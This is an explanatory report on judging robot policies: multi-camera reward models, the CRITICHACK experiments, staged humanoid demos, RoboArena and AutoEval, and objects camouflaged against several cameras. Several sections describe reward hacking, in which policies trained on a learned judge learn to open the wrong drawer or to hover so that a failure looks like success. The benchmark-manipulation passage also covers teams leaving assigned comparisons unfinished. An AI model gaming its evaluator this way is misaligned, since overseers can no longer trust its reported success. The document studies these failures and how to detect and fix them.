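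Detecting blocked cameras and leaving them out works for accidental blocking, but a policy can then gain by blocking the one camera that would expose a failure. Under the minimum rule, blocking a camera lowers the score. Estimates of how much each camera can see are also an unreliable guide to how much to trust it. When Tu and colleagues weighted the original Robometer's scores by visibility in the peg task, the correlation with true progress was 0.646, compared with 0.743 for equal weights.

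Ateş and colleagues trained a policy on their six-camera average. It picked up the cube in 94% of tests, and in about 98% after they added a small program that learned when to move from one stage of the task to the next. They counted successes from positions in the simulator, so a grasp that only looked good would not have counted. Training against an average of six cameras can therefore produce real grasps.

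It is unclear whether six cameras were necessary. Ateş and colleagues also describe a one-camera and a six-camera reward that each used a single description of the finished task, but the robot did not learn the task with either. Their successful reward used separate descriptions for approaching, aligning and grasping, and in the 94% version a distance rule decided which one applied. A gripper hovering well in front of the cube would probably not have reached the grasping stage, however convincing it looked, so the distance rule was itself a useful check.

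### Cameras that move

A single camera can see around an obstacle if it can move. *Recovering the View* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested this in simulation with two-armed robots whose only camera was on a separate third arm. An obstacle was placed between the camera and the object that mattered at that moment, so the policy had to move the camera as well as do the task. The policies had learned from human demonstrations in which obstacles appeared at fixed stages, but in the hardest test they appeared at unexpected times.

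To measure how much the camera's movement helped, they calculated the target's visibility V, the number of its pixels in view divided by the number that would be in view without the obstacle. They subtracted the visibility the camera would have had if it had stayed where it was when the obstacle appeared. If the moving camera shows 70% of the target and the stationary one would show 20%, the gain is 50 percentage points. Both figures use the same positions of the robot and objects, so the gain excludes any improvement caused by the target itself moving into view.

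A better view did not ensure success. In the hardest test, π0.5, a large pretrained robot policy, improved visibility by an average of 34 points but completed only 4% of the tasks. The paper's own policy, A-FAR, gained 35 points and completed 20%, while ACT, an older policy, gained only 19 points but completed about 16%. No policy completed the block-stacking task, even though A-FAR improved visibility there by 34 points.

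These experiments tested policies, and the simulator judged success. If a reward model judged the task through the same moving camera, the policy would partly control the evidence used to judge it. It might learn to stop the camera at an angle from which a failed grasp looks successful. A wrist camera has a milder form of this weakness, since the policy moves the camera whenever it moves the gripper. Rewarding visibility would not fully solve the problem, because the object could be visible while the gap behind it stayed hidden.

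### Training a policy against the score

A reward model can judge recorded attempts well and still be a poor target for training. Tan and colleagues trained policies on their multi-view model and reported 95% success on eight real tasks, compared with 68% for policies trained on a simple success signal. The two setups differed in the whole reward and training system, so the comparison doesn't show what the extra cameras contributed.

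The method adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward at each step, where Φ is the estimated progress, s and s′ are the states before and after the step, and γ is slightly below 1. Over a whole attempt, these terms cancel except for one that depends only on the starting state, so they don't change which policy is best. This prevents the robot from collecting reward by staying in a nearly finished state. Without this form of reward, average success in a three-task test fell from 85% to 41%.

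However, the proof takes the success signal as given. The same reward model supplies that signal, marking the task complete when estimated progress reaches 0.95, so a pose that wrongly raises the estimate to that level earns the full reward. An optional safeguard compares progress measured from a picture of the start with progress measured from a picture of the goal, and gives less weight to estimates that disagree. It may catch unfamiliar scenes, but both estimates use the same current pictures, so an occluded failure could make both wrong.

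In *CRITICHACK*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) directly examined what policies learn from reward models. They trained a robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. They counted an attempt as a success if the robot opened the middle drawer by at least 54 millimetres, and as a *wrong-object failure* if it fell short of that but pulled the upper drawer more than 20 millimetres further out. They took these measurements from the simulator, which the reward models could not access.

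The starting policy had learned from demonstrations and succeeded in 17.2% of 512 test attempts, with wrong-object failures in another 14.1%. Luo, Xu and colleagues then trained copies of it with different rewards, each for 5,040 attempts. As a control, one reward measured how far the middle drawer had actually opened. The changes, in percentage points, were:

| Reward used in training | Success | Wrong-object failures |
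|---|---|---|
| Robometer's final success probability | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer's published training recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| True opening of the middle drawer | +13.9 | +1.6 |

All five policies trained on Robometer's success probability made more wrong-object failures than the starting policy, as did all three in a repeat of the experiment. The control used the same starting policy, training method and number of attempts, so the increase came from the reward. The success rate clearly improved, so checking it alone would have missed the increase in wrong-object failures.

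The effect carried over to a real robot. Luo, Xu and colleagues ran 120 trials each with the starting policy, policies trained on Robometer and policies trained on the true drawer opening, with no further training on the robot. Wrong-object failures occurred in 8.3% of trials with the starting policy, 24.2% after training on Robometer and 10.0% after training on the true drawer opening. Success rates were 10.8%, 17.5% and 20.0%, respectively. The 95% interval for the difference in wrong-object failures between the two trained groups is about 4 to 25 percentage points, so the direction of the difference is clearer than its size.

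### Why Robometer looked accurate

A common test of a reward model is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance. On the starting policy's attempts, Robometer's AUROC was 0.850 overall but only 0.539 when successes were compared with wrong-object failures alone.

The overall figure hid this because wrong-object failures were a minority. Of 424 failures, 72 were wrong-object failures and 352 were other failures, most of which made little progress. Against those, Robometer's AUROC was .914. Weighting the two figures by the number of failures gives

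(72/424) × .539 + (352/424) × .914 ≈ .850.

Opening the wrong drawer looks more like success than most failures do, so a test made up mostly of weak attempts provides little evidence of how a reward model would score it.

Training changes this mix of failures. It favours attempts that score well but penalises policies for moving far from where they started. If β is the strength of that penalty, the ideal result of training makes each attempt with reward r more frequent in proportion to e^(r/β). The new share of an outcome is

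old share × (average of e^(r/β) for that outcome) / (average of e^(r/β) for all attempts).

This implies that, when training pressure is weak, an outcome becomes more common if its mean reward is above the mean for the attempts it competes with. In the drawer task, a wrong-object failure could replace any other kind of attempt, so the relevant comparison is the mean for all attempts. Robometer's mean score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-object failures and 0.32 for all attempts. Successes and wrong-object failures both scored well above the overall mean, so the rule predicted that both would become more common.

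The other failures must have averaged about 0.18 to give the overall mean. In a rough calculation that gives every attempt the mean score for its outcome and sets β to 0.5, successes rise from 17% to 30% and wrong-object failures from 14% to 23%. The actual figures after training were about 27% and 25%. Luo, Xu and colleagues made a more careful prediction from the scores of all 512 attempts, which closely matched the rise in successes but underestimated the rise in wrong-object failures, predicting about 7 points when the actual rise was 10. The calculation only changes how often existing behaviour occurs, whereas training can also create new behaviour.

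Stronger optimization can eventually reduce success. In a more restricted experiment, the policy could only choose among 24 fixed patterns of random input to an otherwise unchanged robot controller. One such policy, trained on Robometer's score, went from 12 successes to 4 in 64 attempts, while wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54. Training on the true outcome instead produced 54 successes. Most of the patterns that Robometer scored highest opened the wrong drawer.

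### Predicting the failure before training

Luo, Xu and colleagues tested the rule on a second task, placing a bright red cube on a wooden block. A second cube, either blue or nearly the same red, stood nearby as a decoy. The starting policy mostly chose a cube by its position, so the relevant comparison was between stacking the target and stacking the decoy instead.

Robometer scored stacks higher when they used the cube in the second of two positions. When the near-red decoy was in that position, wrong stacks averaged 0.67 and correct ones 0.55. The team predicted that training with Robometer would make wrong stacks more common, and they rose from 20% to 69% of attempts. When the target was in the second position, training eliminated wrong stacks. Training also eliminated them with the target in the first position when the decoy alternated between near-red and blue, because Robometer scored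 blue-decoy stacks much lower. The team had predicted both results.

Across both tasks, the rule predicted the right direction in all nine experiments that trained the full policy. Seven of the predictions were made before training. The check needs between 120 and 512 attempts by the starting policy, far fewer than the 5,040 in a single training run, but someone has to label each outcome. An evaluator also has to think of the wrong-object category in advance, so a trick that nobody has labelled could still become more common without anyone noticing.

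The researchers used this explanation to design a fix for the reward. After each attempt, they returned to the simulator states behind the eight frames, put every object the instruction did not name back in its original position, and rendered new pictures for Robometer to score. A robot that had opened the upper drawer now appeared beside an unmoved drawer and received little credit. This *re-rendered reward* gave wrong-object failures in the drawer task a mean of 0.19, below the overall mean of 0.27.

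Training with the repaired reward raised drawer success by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by only 1.9, about the same as the control reward. In the stacking arrangement that had gone wrong, success rose from 19% to 82%, and the final policies never stacked the decoy. On the real robot, the repaired policies had wrong-object failures in 10.8% of trials, compared with 24.2% for the original Robometer policies.

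Producing new pictures without moving the objects back did not help, so the improvement came from the reset. A simpler rule that gave no reward if any unnamed object moved by more than a millimetre also failed. Of the starting policy's 88 successful drawer attempts, 85 had nudged another drawer that far, and training with this rule reduced successes to 25 in 512. The successful repair needs a simulator that can restore earlier states, so it can't directly score training attempts on a physical robot.

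### Would more cameras have helped?

Robometer scored the attempts from one external camera. The policy used two other cameras to choose its movements, but Robometer did not receive their images. Luo, Xu and colleagues did not test Robometer with more cameras, so the claim that more views would not have helped is an inference.

In the drawer task, the wrong drawer was in plain sight, but Robometer misread which drawer the instruction meant. When the researchers changed the instruction to "open the top drawer" and kept the same pictures, Robometer still gave higher scores to attempts that opened the middle drawer. An instruction to pick up a cup brought all the scores close to zero, so Robometer did respond to the general kind of task. It would probably have misinterpreted a second picture of the same open drawer in the same way.

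The stacking result leaves more room for doubt. If Robometer favoured the second position because of the camera's angle, it might have favoured the first with a camera on the other side, and the two preferences might have partly cancelled, but only an experiment with both cameras could show this.

Luo, Xu and colleagues did succeed with a second judge that used different cameras. They trained a small program on features from the policy's two cameras, using 384 drawer attempts labelled by the simulator, and multiplied its estimated probability of success by Robometer's. Multiplying is somewhat like taking the minimum, since a low score from either judge keeps the result low. Starting from another drawer policy, this raised success by 15.5 points without increasing wrong-object failures. But the program did just as well without Robometer, and it was trained on correct labels as well as different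 views, so the cameras may not explain the gain.

The rule about mean rewards also applies to the number of cameras. Suppose 10% of a starting policy's attempts are real grasps, 10% are hovers that look like grasps only from the front camera, and 80% are obvious misses. Each camera's reward is 0.9 if the attempt looks like a grasp from that camera and 0.1 otherwise.

| Cameras and rule | Mean reward for a hover | Mean for all attempts | Hovers at first |
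|---|---|---|---|
| Front camera only | 0.90 | 0.26 | increase |
| Mean of front and side | 0.50 | 0.22 | increase |
| Mean of front and five others | 0.23 | 0.19 | increase slightly |
| Minimum of front and side | 0.10 | 0.18 | decrease |

Averaging the scores from six cameras initially makes hovers more common, even when five of the cameras expose them, because a hover still scores higher than the obvious misses that make up most attempts. Real grasps score far higher and increase faster, so they should soon raise the overall mean above 0.23, after which hovers decline. With two averaged cameras, hovers start to decline much later. Using the minimum score reduces hovers from the start, provided that blocked cameras do not also reject most of the real grasps.

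None of the experiments described here tests this prediction by changing only the number of reward cameras used to train a policy. Such a test would train copies of one policy on one, two or more views, with the mean, the minimum and joint processing as separate conditions. A simulator would then count real grasps and hovers. On a physical robot, researchers could keep one camera out of the reward and use it only to judge the finished policies.

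That held-out camera would have to stay out of every training decision. If researchers repeatedly chose the policy that looked best through it, they would be selecting for failures that look like successes from that camera too. Tu and colleagues had a related problem when they used some of their test camera groups to choose between versions of their model, and they acknowledged that those groups were no longer completely unseen. The held-out camera's images also need to be scored by a method that does not make the same mistakes as the reward model. If Robometer scored the images of the cabinet, it might well approve the wrong drawer again, whereas measuring the middle drawer with a ruler would show that it had not opened.

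## Robot demonstrations and independent evaluators

Measuring what a robot did, such as whether it opened a drawer, doesn't show who decided how its arm should move. That question arose after Tesla presented its humanoid robot Optimus to investors, analysts and fans near Los Angeles on 10 October 2024. The robots poured drinks, gave high fives and played rock, paper, scissors. Guests could walk around them, and everything the guests saw really happened. But Tesla employees elsewhere oversaw many of these interactions, according to unnamed sources in The Star's *Tesla Optimus Bots were remotely operated at Cybercab event* (2024), a Bloomberg report. The same sources said the robots walked without outside control.

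### What more cameras could not show

*Tesla Demonstrated its Optimus Robot* (2024), a blog post that draws on an interview with the roboticist Christian Hubicki, distinguishes three ways to control a robot: a fixed routine, software on the robot that responds to events as they happen, and remote operation by a person. If a person and a program send the same commands to the motors, the arm moves the same way and every camera around the robot records the same pictures. A camera in the operators' room would have shown the difference, but Tesla controlled access to that room.

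The robots' movements gave some clues. Hubicki said that he and other roboticists could tell immediately that people were operating the robots' upper bodies. Each robot also had a different voice and answered at once, with gestures. Yet Gene Munster, an investor, said afterwards that he had been "fooled". An expert could therefore learn more from the existing view than most guests would have learned from many more cameras. These clues will become less useful as software gets better at imitating human movement and speech.

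Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, did not mention the operators on the webcast. The next day Robert Scoble, a guest, posted that a human was assisting the robots, according to Business Standard's *How Tesla's robots delivered drinks and smiles, but were 'not machines'*. When a guest asked, a voice from one robot also said a human was assisting it. Axios' *Tesla Optimus humanoid robot needed human help at AI event* (2024) reports that on 16 October the Tesla engineer Milan Kovac wrote that "of course they were human assisted to some extent".

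Tesla apparently never said the robots were fully autonomous, and the blog post found no case of an operator lying when asked. One of Bloomberg's sources said Musk had asked for the robots only about three weeks earlier, too late to get the software ready. So although the demonstration was in effect staged, it is unclear whether anyone meant to deceive the guests.

Tesla controlled the robot's voice, so a claim of full autonomy made through it would have been weak evidence. The admission was believable because Tesla had little reason to invent something that made its product look worse.

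Guests might have tried an unscripted request, such as asking for a drink in a cup that stood upside down. This would have exposed a fixed routine but not a remote operator, who would probably have handled the request better than the software of the time. Playing rock, paper, scissors with strangers showed intelligence, but that intelligence may have been the operator's.

Radio traffic would have been more useful. A receiver near the robot could show that it was exchanging data, but encryption would hide the content, and the company might be streaming video only for safety. Switching off the link is a better test because a remotely operated arm would stop, although an autonomous robot would also stop if its software ran on a distant server.

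| Source of the commands | Unscripted request | Radio link off |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed routine on the robot | fails | continues |
| Software on the robot | may succeed | continues |
| Software on a distant server | may succeed | stops |
| Remote operator | usually succeeds | stops |

Guests would have to make the request while the link was off, because if they ran the two tests separately, a robot could pass one with an operator's help and the other with a fixed routine. Control logs, which list each command with its time and source, could also show whether commands came from a person or a distant server. But Tesla would supply the logs, so an outsider would need to record them during the event or compare them with independently measured radio traffic.

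A week after the event, Tesla released a video of Optimus walking around one of its facilities, with text stating that the software ran on the robot's own computer. The blog post welcomed the labels for playback speed and type of control, but pointed out that the setting was controlled and that nobody outside Tesla knew how many takes it had needed.

Accidents sometimes provide evidence about how a robot is controlled. *Tesla promotes Optimus as its next big breakthrough* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) describes an Optimus in Miami that knocked over some water bottles, raised both hands towards its head and fell backwards. Some viewers thought an operator had been taking off a headset, which would explain the gesture, but the cause of the fall is unknown.

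### XPeng's cut and UBTech's second video

In November 2025 two Chinese companies answered accusations of fakery with new evidence. The carmaker XPeng showed a humanoid called IRON in Guangzhou on 5 November, and it walked so naturally that many viewers thought it was a woman in a suit. The next morning XPeng's head, He Xiaopeng, released a video of the robot's inner workings, according to City News Service's *Too Human to Be a Robot*. That evening XPeng switched the robot on in front of an audience and cut open the covering of its leg. According to newmobility.news' *Xpeng cuts open Iron robot on stage* (2025), a company engineer did the cutting and the robot then walked off stage.

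The video could show that XPeng had built such a machine, but not that the machine was the figure on stage. The cut connected the two, because reporters saw motors and a metal frame inside a figure that then walked. According to Dao Insights' *Chinese company creates humanoid robot*, some sceptics replied that the suit might contain a person with an artificial leg. This is far-fetched, but the cut didn't rule it out, because XPeng chose where to make it. If a reporter had picked at random from two arms, two legs and the torso, a performer with one artificial leg would have gone undetected only one time in five. Even then, the cut would have shown only that nobody was inside. Somebody could still have operated the robot from another room, as at Tesla's event.

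A video of hundreds of UBTech's Walker S2 humanoids in a warehouse appeared on 14 November. Zhang (2025), in the South China Morning Post, describes them turning their heads in unison and marching into shipping containers. Three days later, UBTECH (2025) announced that it had begun delivering the first several hundred. Brett Adcock, who runs the American competitor Figure, alleged tampering rather than staging, claiming that only the robot in front was real and that the reflections on the others showed they were computer-generated.

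VnExpress' *‘It is fake’* reports that UBTech replied that all the footage was real and released an unedited drone video with its original sound. In a continuous shot, the reflections and the gaps between robots must change to match the drone's path, so it would take far more work to forge than footage from a few fixed angles. The video was therefore good evidence against Adcock's claim, even though UBTech controlled it.

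Neither video could show how well the robots worked or whether customers had received them. Customers' delivery records could test the sales claim. According to MERICS, a German institute that studies China, UBTech said in January 2026 that the Walker S2 was at most half as efficient as human workers. The Express Tribune reports that a UBTech executive urged sceptics to visit factories. Visitors can open doors and count robots that a film crew left out, but a company that knows the date can prepare. Weapons inspectors value unannounced visits for this reason.

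### Evaluators who choose their own tests

Tesla, XPeng and UBTech each arranged the scene in which people judged their robots. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) has outside evaluators arrange the scenes instead. Evaluators at seven universities compared seven policies designed to handle many tasks in unfamiliar places.

An evaluator asks a central server for two policies. The server picks them at random and provides only their network addresses, so the evaluator doesn't know whose they are. This *blinding* makes it harder to favour a colleague's policy or a famous one. The evaluator arranges some objects, writes an instruction and runs both policies from nearly the same starting position. They give each policy a progress score from 0 to 100, choose the one they prefer and explain why. Because the evaluator is in the room, they can look behind the gripper or pick up the cup.

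The simplest way to turn these choices into a ranking is the Bradley–Terry model, the same formula used to turn choices between clips into a reward. Here each policy has an ability θ in place of a clip's total reward. The model can rank two policies that were never compared directly by using their comparisons with other policies.

This treats all comparisons as if they took place under the same conditions, but an evaluator may set a task that neither policy can do. Atreya and colleagues therefore add a difficulty τ for each kind of task. In the basic case, A wins if it succeeds and B fails, with probability

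σ(θ_A − τ) × (1 − σ(θ_B − τ)),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). With abilities of 1 and 0 and a difficulty of 0, A wins 37% of comparisons and B wins 13%. In the other half, both succeed or both fail. With a difficulty of 5, A wins 1.8% and B 0.7%, so the task hardly separates them. The full version also lets a policy be unusually good or bad at one kind of task, and averages over the kinds. Nobody has to label the tasks, because the program infers the kinds from the evaluators' preferences.

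The evaluators made 612 comparisons, each between two of the seven policies. To check the resulting ranking, they also ran the other five policies on each task, which brought the total to 4,284 attempts, and ranked all seven by average progress. RoboArena's ranking agreed with this reference better than the ranking from a conventional evaluation with 17 fixed tasks and 44 attempts per policy. About 100 comparisons were enough for a good ranking.

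The reference ranking used the same evaluators and tasks as RoboArena's own ranking, which gave RoboArena an advantage. The result is good evidence that the 17 standard tasks represented this wider collection of tasks poorly, but weaker evidence that the collection represents what people will eventually ask robots to do.

Using several laboratories averages out errors that differ between them, such as those from lighting and furniture. But every site had the same model of arm and gripper and similar cameras. If this equipment favours one policy, adding more laboratories won't remove that advantage, because it is a shared error like the glare that affected all three cameras.

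The evaluators' criteria can also be a shared source of error. Evaluators often gave two policies equal progress scores but clearly preferred one, for instance because it moved more swiftly or confidently. That preference may be reasonable, but if evaluators in every laboratory share it, a policy that moves confidently could be preferred in all of them without completing more tasks.

RoboArena also can't fully rule out hidden human help, which was the concern with Optimus. Each policy runs on a remote server that its owner controls. The server receives camera images and sends back commands, so an evaluator could not tell from the robot's movements alone whether a person had helped. There is no report that anyone did this, but blinding the evaluator would not prevent it.

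### Manipulation and wider tests in 2026

Atreya and colleagues had warned that they had not tested RoboArena against dishonest evaluators, and that a measure can become less reliable once people try to score well on it. By June 2026, the maintainers had seen "some evidence of benchmark manipulation" and had taken steps to protect the results, according to Pertsch (2026) in *Benchmark manipulation allegations on RoboArena*. The robotics newsletter It Can Think reported in *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* that some teams had volunteered as evaluators but often did not complete the comparisons that the server assigned them. The leaderboard now marks policies with few results.

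Unfinished comparisons can distort a ranking even if every submitted verdict is honest. If a policy wins 50 comparisons out of 100 and its owners leave half of the losses unfinished, its recorded win rate rises from 50% to 67%. Blinding should make this difficult, but a team that hosts its own policy could tell when it was being tested by watching for requests to its server while its robot moved. Unfinished comparisons could be counted as losses or reassigned to another laboratory, though honest teams also leave comparisons unfinished because of crashes and broken robots.

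In *RoboColosseum*, Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to solve the staffing problem by hiring up to 30 full-time operators. They made 5,699 blinded comparisons involving five robot policies and three general-purpose AI agents, at 124 sites including homes, offices and factories. They used four types of robot: a cheap arm, the Franka arm from RoboArena, a two-armed machine and a humanoid.

In a separate set of tests, the researchers trained the robot policies on the same 100 demonstrations per task and ranked them on each type of robot. The rankings agreed only weakly, scoring 0.24 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). A ranking of policies on one kind of arm, even with results from many laboratories, may therefore be a poor guide to their ranking on another kind. However, each robot had its own five tasks, so the differences between tasks may explain part of the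 disagreement.

The humanoid results also depended heavily on the criterion. No policy completed any of the robot's five tasks, so all had a success rate of zero, but their average progress ranged from 13.3% to 23.2%.

### Automatic tests on real robots

Independent evaluation is hard to repeat and takes a lot of work. Atreya and colleagues acknowledge that when evaluators choose their own scenes, it is difficult to change one condition, such as the camera angle, while holding the rest constant. Evaluating one earlier policy, OpenVLA, took more than 2,500 attempts and over 100 hours of human work.

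*AutoEval* (Zhou, Atreya and colleagues, 2025) automated most of this work on real robots. Outside researchers can submit a policy over the internet, and a robot arm runs it. A vision-language model that the team trained on about 1,000 pictures of the scene then answers a question such as whether the drawer is open. Another policy, trained on about 100 demonstrations, puts the objects back for the next attempt. If the reset fails repeatedly, the system calls a person.

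Zhou and colleagues compared AutoEval with human evaluation for six policies on five tasks, including opening a drawer, folding a cloth and putting a plastic eggplant in a sink. The average correlation between the success rates was 0.942, where 1 is a perfect linear match. To measure ranking mistakes, they took the largest gap in human-measured success rate between each policy and any policy that AutoEval ranked in the wrong order relative to it, then averaged these gaps across policies. The average was 0.015, or 1.5 percentage points, so AutoEval seldom misordered policies whose success rates were far apart.

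In one 24-hour test, a single robot completed about 850 attempts and needed human help three times. Zhou and colleagues estimate that running these attempts takes about three minutes of a person's time, compared with 16 hours by hand. For a policy that succeeds half the time, the standard error of the measured success rate falls from about 7 percentage points after 50 attempts to less than 2 after 850.

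The team also tested one policy in nine consecutive rounds of 50 attempts each. The first seven results stayed within about 10 points of their typical level, but performance fell after roughly eight hours, which the team attributed to overheating motors. They now pause the robot for 20 minutes every six hours.

Running more trials does not correct errors in judging whether each one succeeded. When Zhou and colleagues examined 50 eggplant trials, they found three that AutoEval had wrongly counted as successes, mainly because the robot had failed to reset the scene. An eggplant left in the sink from one attempt would look like a success in the next from any camera angle, but comparing images from before and after each attempt would catch the error.

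*RoboWorld* (2026) further reduces the resources needed for evaluation by replacing the robot with a learned simulator that generates the pictures from three cameras. Starting from RoboArena's recorded scenes, and with OpenAI's GPT-4o as the judge, it scored eight policies using the equivalent of 100 hours on one graphics processor. Its scores had a correlation of 0.989 with the real leaderboard.

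These high correlations come from policies that nobody had trained to satisfy the automatic judge. If developers used AutoEval's verdicts as a reward, they could end up rewarding attempts that it wrongly judged successful, as happened with learned reward models in the drawer experiments. To check for this, a person could measure the drawer gap in a random sample of attempts and count the drawer as open only if the gap was at least 1.5 centimetres, as the human evaluations did.

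## Objects designed to deceive several cameras or sensor types

A robot in training finds misleading poses by trial and error, but a designer can produce misleading views more directly by calculating what each camera will record and changing an object's surface or shape until every picture looks as intended. Researchers have used this method to design objects that blend into a scene from many directions, cast chosen shadows, or avoid detection by both the camera and the laser scanner of a self-driving car. Each extra view or sensor adds a requirement, and in some cases the requirements conflict.

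### Painting a box to match its background

Hiding an object from one known camera is easy in principle. The designer photographs the scene from the camera's position without the object, then puts the object in place and paints each visible point to match the same spot in the photograph. The object disappears into the background when viewed from exactly that position in the same light.

A second camera makes an object harder to camouflage wherever both cameras can see the same point on its surface. The point has only one colour, but each camera sees it against a different part of the background. Suppose a box stands in front of a brick wall partly covered in ivy. Behind one point on the box, the left camera would see dark ivy and the right camera pale brick. On a brightness scale from 0 to 100, the ivy is 20 and the brick is 80.

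| Brightness of the paint | Mismatch from the left | Mismatch from the right |
|---|---|---|
| 20, like the ivy | 0 | 60 |
| 80, like the brick | 60 | 0 |
| 50, the average | 30 | 30 |

If people notice any mismatch above 20, the average colour reveals the box in both pictures. Either of the other colours hides this point completely from one camera, so someone looking through one camera chosen at random would miss it half the time, while someone comparing both pictures would always find it.

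The conflict is smaller when the background is close behind the object. If one camera faces a wall straight on and another views the same point on the object from 20 degrees to the side, their lines of sight reach the wall about 18 centimetres apart when it is half a metre behind that point. When the wall is ten metres behind, they reach it about 3.6 metres apart, where the scenery may be quite different.

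If no two cameras see the same part of an object's surface, the designer can paint each part separately for the camera that sees it. For example, four cameras could each face one side of a tall box, with each side painted to match the background from its camera's position. A fifth camera elsewhere would see at least one side painted for another camera, and that side would match the background only by luck.

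In *Camouflaging an Object from Many Viewpoints* (2014), Owens, Barnes and colleagues compared several ways of dealing with these conflicts. They photographed each of 37 scenes about 10 to 25 times, computed a pattern for an imaginary box and drew the box into a photograph left out of the calculation. The simplest method averaged the colours the photographs gave for each point. Other methods projected one photograph onto some faces of the box and another onto the rest. The most elaborate methods weighed mismatches at the box's edges against stretched patterns and visible seams.

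Viewers had 45 seconds to say whether a picture contained a box and, if so, to click on it. About half the pictures did. The viewers' error rate was 9% when the program had averaged the colours, 25% when it had projected photographs in random order, and 30% with the two best methods. These rates include false alarms, so they understate how well the boxes were hidden. With one of the two best methods, viewers missed 46% of the boxes.

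As in the ivy example, matching a few views well worked better than matching all of them slightly. But a pattern that matched a few views well could stand out from others. In one scene, the pattern hid the box from people looking along a log but made it conspicuous to people facing the log.

The team also wrapped a real box in paper printed with a pattern, but colour mismatches and shading were visible. The computer scientist James Hays pointed out in an MIT News report that the researchers took their photographs under roughly constant lighting, whereas a real covering would have to work throughout the day.

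### A neural network chooses the pattern

In *GANmouflage*, Guo, Collins and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network to choose the colours. For each point on an object's surface, the network receives image details from the corresponding spot in each photograph, the direction of each camera and the direction the surface faces. It returns a single colour for the point.

Two measures guide the training. One compares the painted object with the background it covers. The other comes from a second network, the discriminator, which learns to distinguish image patches containing the object from patches of ordinary scenery, while the first network learns colours that make this harder. Guo and colleagues trained a separate network for each of 36 scenes and varied the object's position and size so that the discriminator could not memorise it.

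They then asked 267 people to find cubes in one study and 375 others to find animal shapes in another. Each participant saw one picture of each scene, from a camera position that the researchers had kept out of training, and had up to 60 seconds to click on the object, which was present in every picture. The table gives the share of trials in which people failed to find it.

| How the program chose the pattern | Cubes | Animal shapes |
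|---|---|---|
| Averaged colours | 16.09% | 36.46% |
| Photographs projected one after another, clearest views first | 40.32% | 52.50% |
| Best earlier method for cubes | 44.66% | not applicable |
| GANmouflage with two photographs | 51.58% | not tested |
| GANmouflage with four photographs | 53.95% | 61.93% |

The best earlier method, from Owens and colleagues, required flat faces, so it could not cover an animal. Complex shapes are also difficult because each camera shows a different set of points on the surface. People nevertheless missed the animals more often than the cubes with every method tried on both, perhaps because a thin animal hides less of the background.

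The network receives two photographs of the scene in one version and four in the other, and in both it has to hide the object from new positions. The two versions did not differ significantly in the human study (p = 0.28). The four-photograph version did better on automatic measures, because with only two photographs the network sometimes had no picture of the background for one of the object's faces.

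### What a second look would add

Each participant saw a scene from only one position, so the study does not show how often two people would miss the cube if they looked from different positions and compared what they saw. If each misses it in 54% of trials, both could miss it in between 8% and 54% of trials, or in 29% if their errors are independent.

A cluttered scene may make the cube hard to find from every viewpoint, which would raise the joint figure. The log scene shows an effect that would lower it, because the pattern hides the box from one group of viewers by exposing it to another. Guo and colleagues could measure the joint figure from pictures like those they already have, by checking whether people miss the same object in two reserved views.

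Moving would make the task easier for the viewer. Suppose the cube is 5 metres away and the background is 15 metres away. When the viewer steps one metre to the side, the scenery visible just past the cube's edge shifts by two metres, but the painted pattern stays fixed to the cube. An edge that matched the background before the step would probably not match it afterwards.

Two pictures taken at the same moment from different positions also reveal distance. A person's eyes are about 6.5 centimetres apart, so their lines of sight to something 5 metres away differ by about 0.75 degrees, compared with 0.25 degrees for something 15 metres away. Ivy painted on the cube would therefore appear to be as far away as the cube. Avoiding this would require the same point to show a different colour to each eye. A plain cube in front of a plain wall could still escape detection because there would be few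 details to compare, but most scenes in these studies had plenty.

An object's shadow depends on its shape and the light, so paint cannot remove it. In one scene, Guo and colleagues added the shadow of a real cube to the photographs. The network included part of the shadow in its pattern, and the result looked much the same as before. A viewer could still notice the shadow on the floor, and outdoors it would move during the day.

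### Shapes that fit several silhouettes

Paint also doesn't change an object's silhouette, its outline against a bright background. Each camera's lines of sight through the silhouette form a cone, and the object must lie inside it. With several cameras, the object must lie where all the cones overlap. This overlap, called the *visual hull*, a term Aldo Laurentini introduced in 1994, is the largest shape that fits all the silhouettes.

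The real object may be smaller than its visual hull, the largest shape consistent with the outlines the cameras see. If two distant cameras view a ball at right angles to each other, the hull has 27% more volume than the ball. A third camera at right angles to both reduces the excess to 12%, and more cameras bring the hull steadily closer to the ball.

Some of the excess never disappears with a cup. Light passes through the gap in the handle, so some cameras can show it, but any line of sight that enters the cup's mouth ends at the wall or base. From any given direction, an empty cup therefore has the same silhouette as one filled to the rim with plaster.

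A designer can use the unseen space to save material. A block made of 1,000 small cubes, ten along each edge, has a square silhouette of 100 cells when distant cameras look straight at its front, side or top. The designer can produce all three silhouettes with only 100 cubes, held up by thin wires and arranged so that every line of sight meets exactly one cube.

The designer would need more cubes to fool a fourth camera. In the simplest arrangement, each layer has the same pattern as the one below, shifted by one place. A camera looking horizontally along one of the block's diagonals would show light through about four-fifths of the outline unless the designer filled the gaps. However, a closed shell one cube thick needs only 488 cubes and has the same silhouettes as the solid block from every direction. More cameras outside the shell would not reveal the deception, but a scale would show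 that about half the weight was missing.

The designer in this example is imitating a real block, whose silhouettes cannot contradict each other because the same object produces them all. Extra silhouettes reduce the number of other shapes that fit, but they never make it impossible for the designer to match them all. As with the residual test, agreement shows only that something fits the evidence.

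Silhouettes that the designer chooses freely can conflict. If two distant cameras look horizontally from the front and the side, their silhouettes are compatible as long as both cover the same heights. A third silhouette, from above, may conflict with those two. Suppose that, at a certain height, the front camera must show material only on the left, and the side camera only at the back. The object must then have material at the back left, so if the silhouette from above is empty there, no object can produce all three.

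*Shadow Art*, a 2009 paper by the computer scientists Niloy Mitra and Mark Pauly, deals with conflicts between the shadows that a single object must cast. Their program takes several black-and-white pictures, which can be of unrelated things, and a light direction for each. It then computes a sculpture that casts the pictures as shadows. The program begins with the hull of all the desired shadows, which is the largest possible candidate for the sculpture. If even the hull leaves part of a shadow unfilled, no sculpture can cast the whole set.

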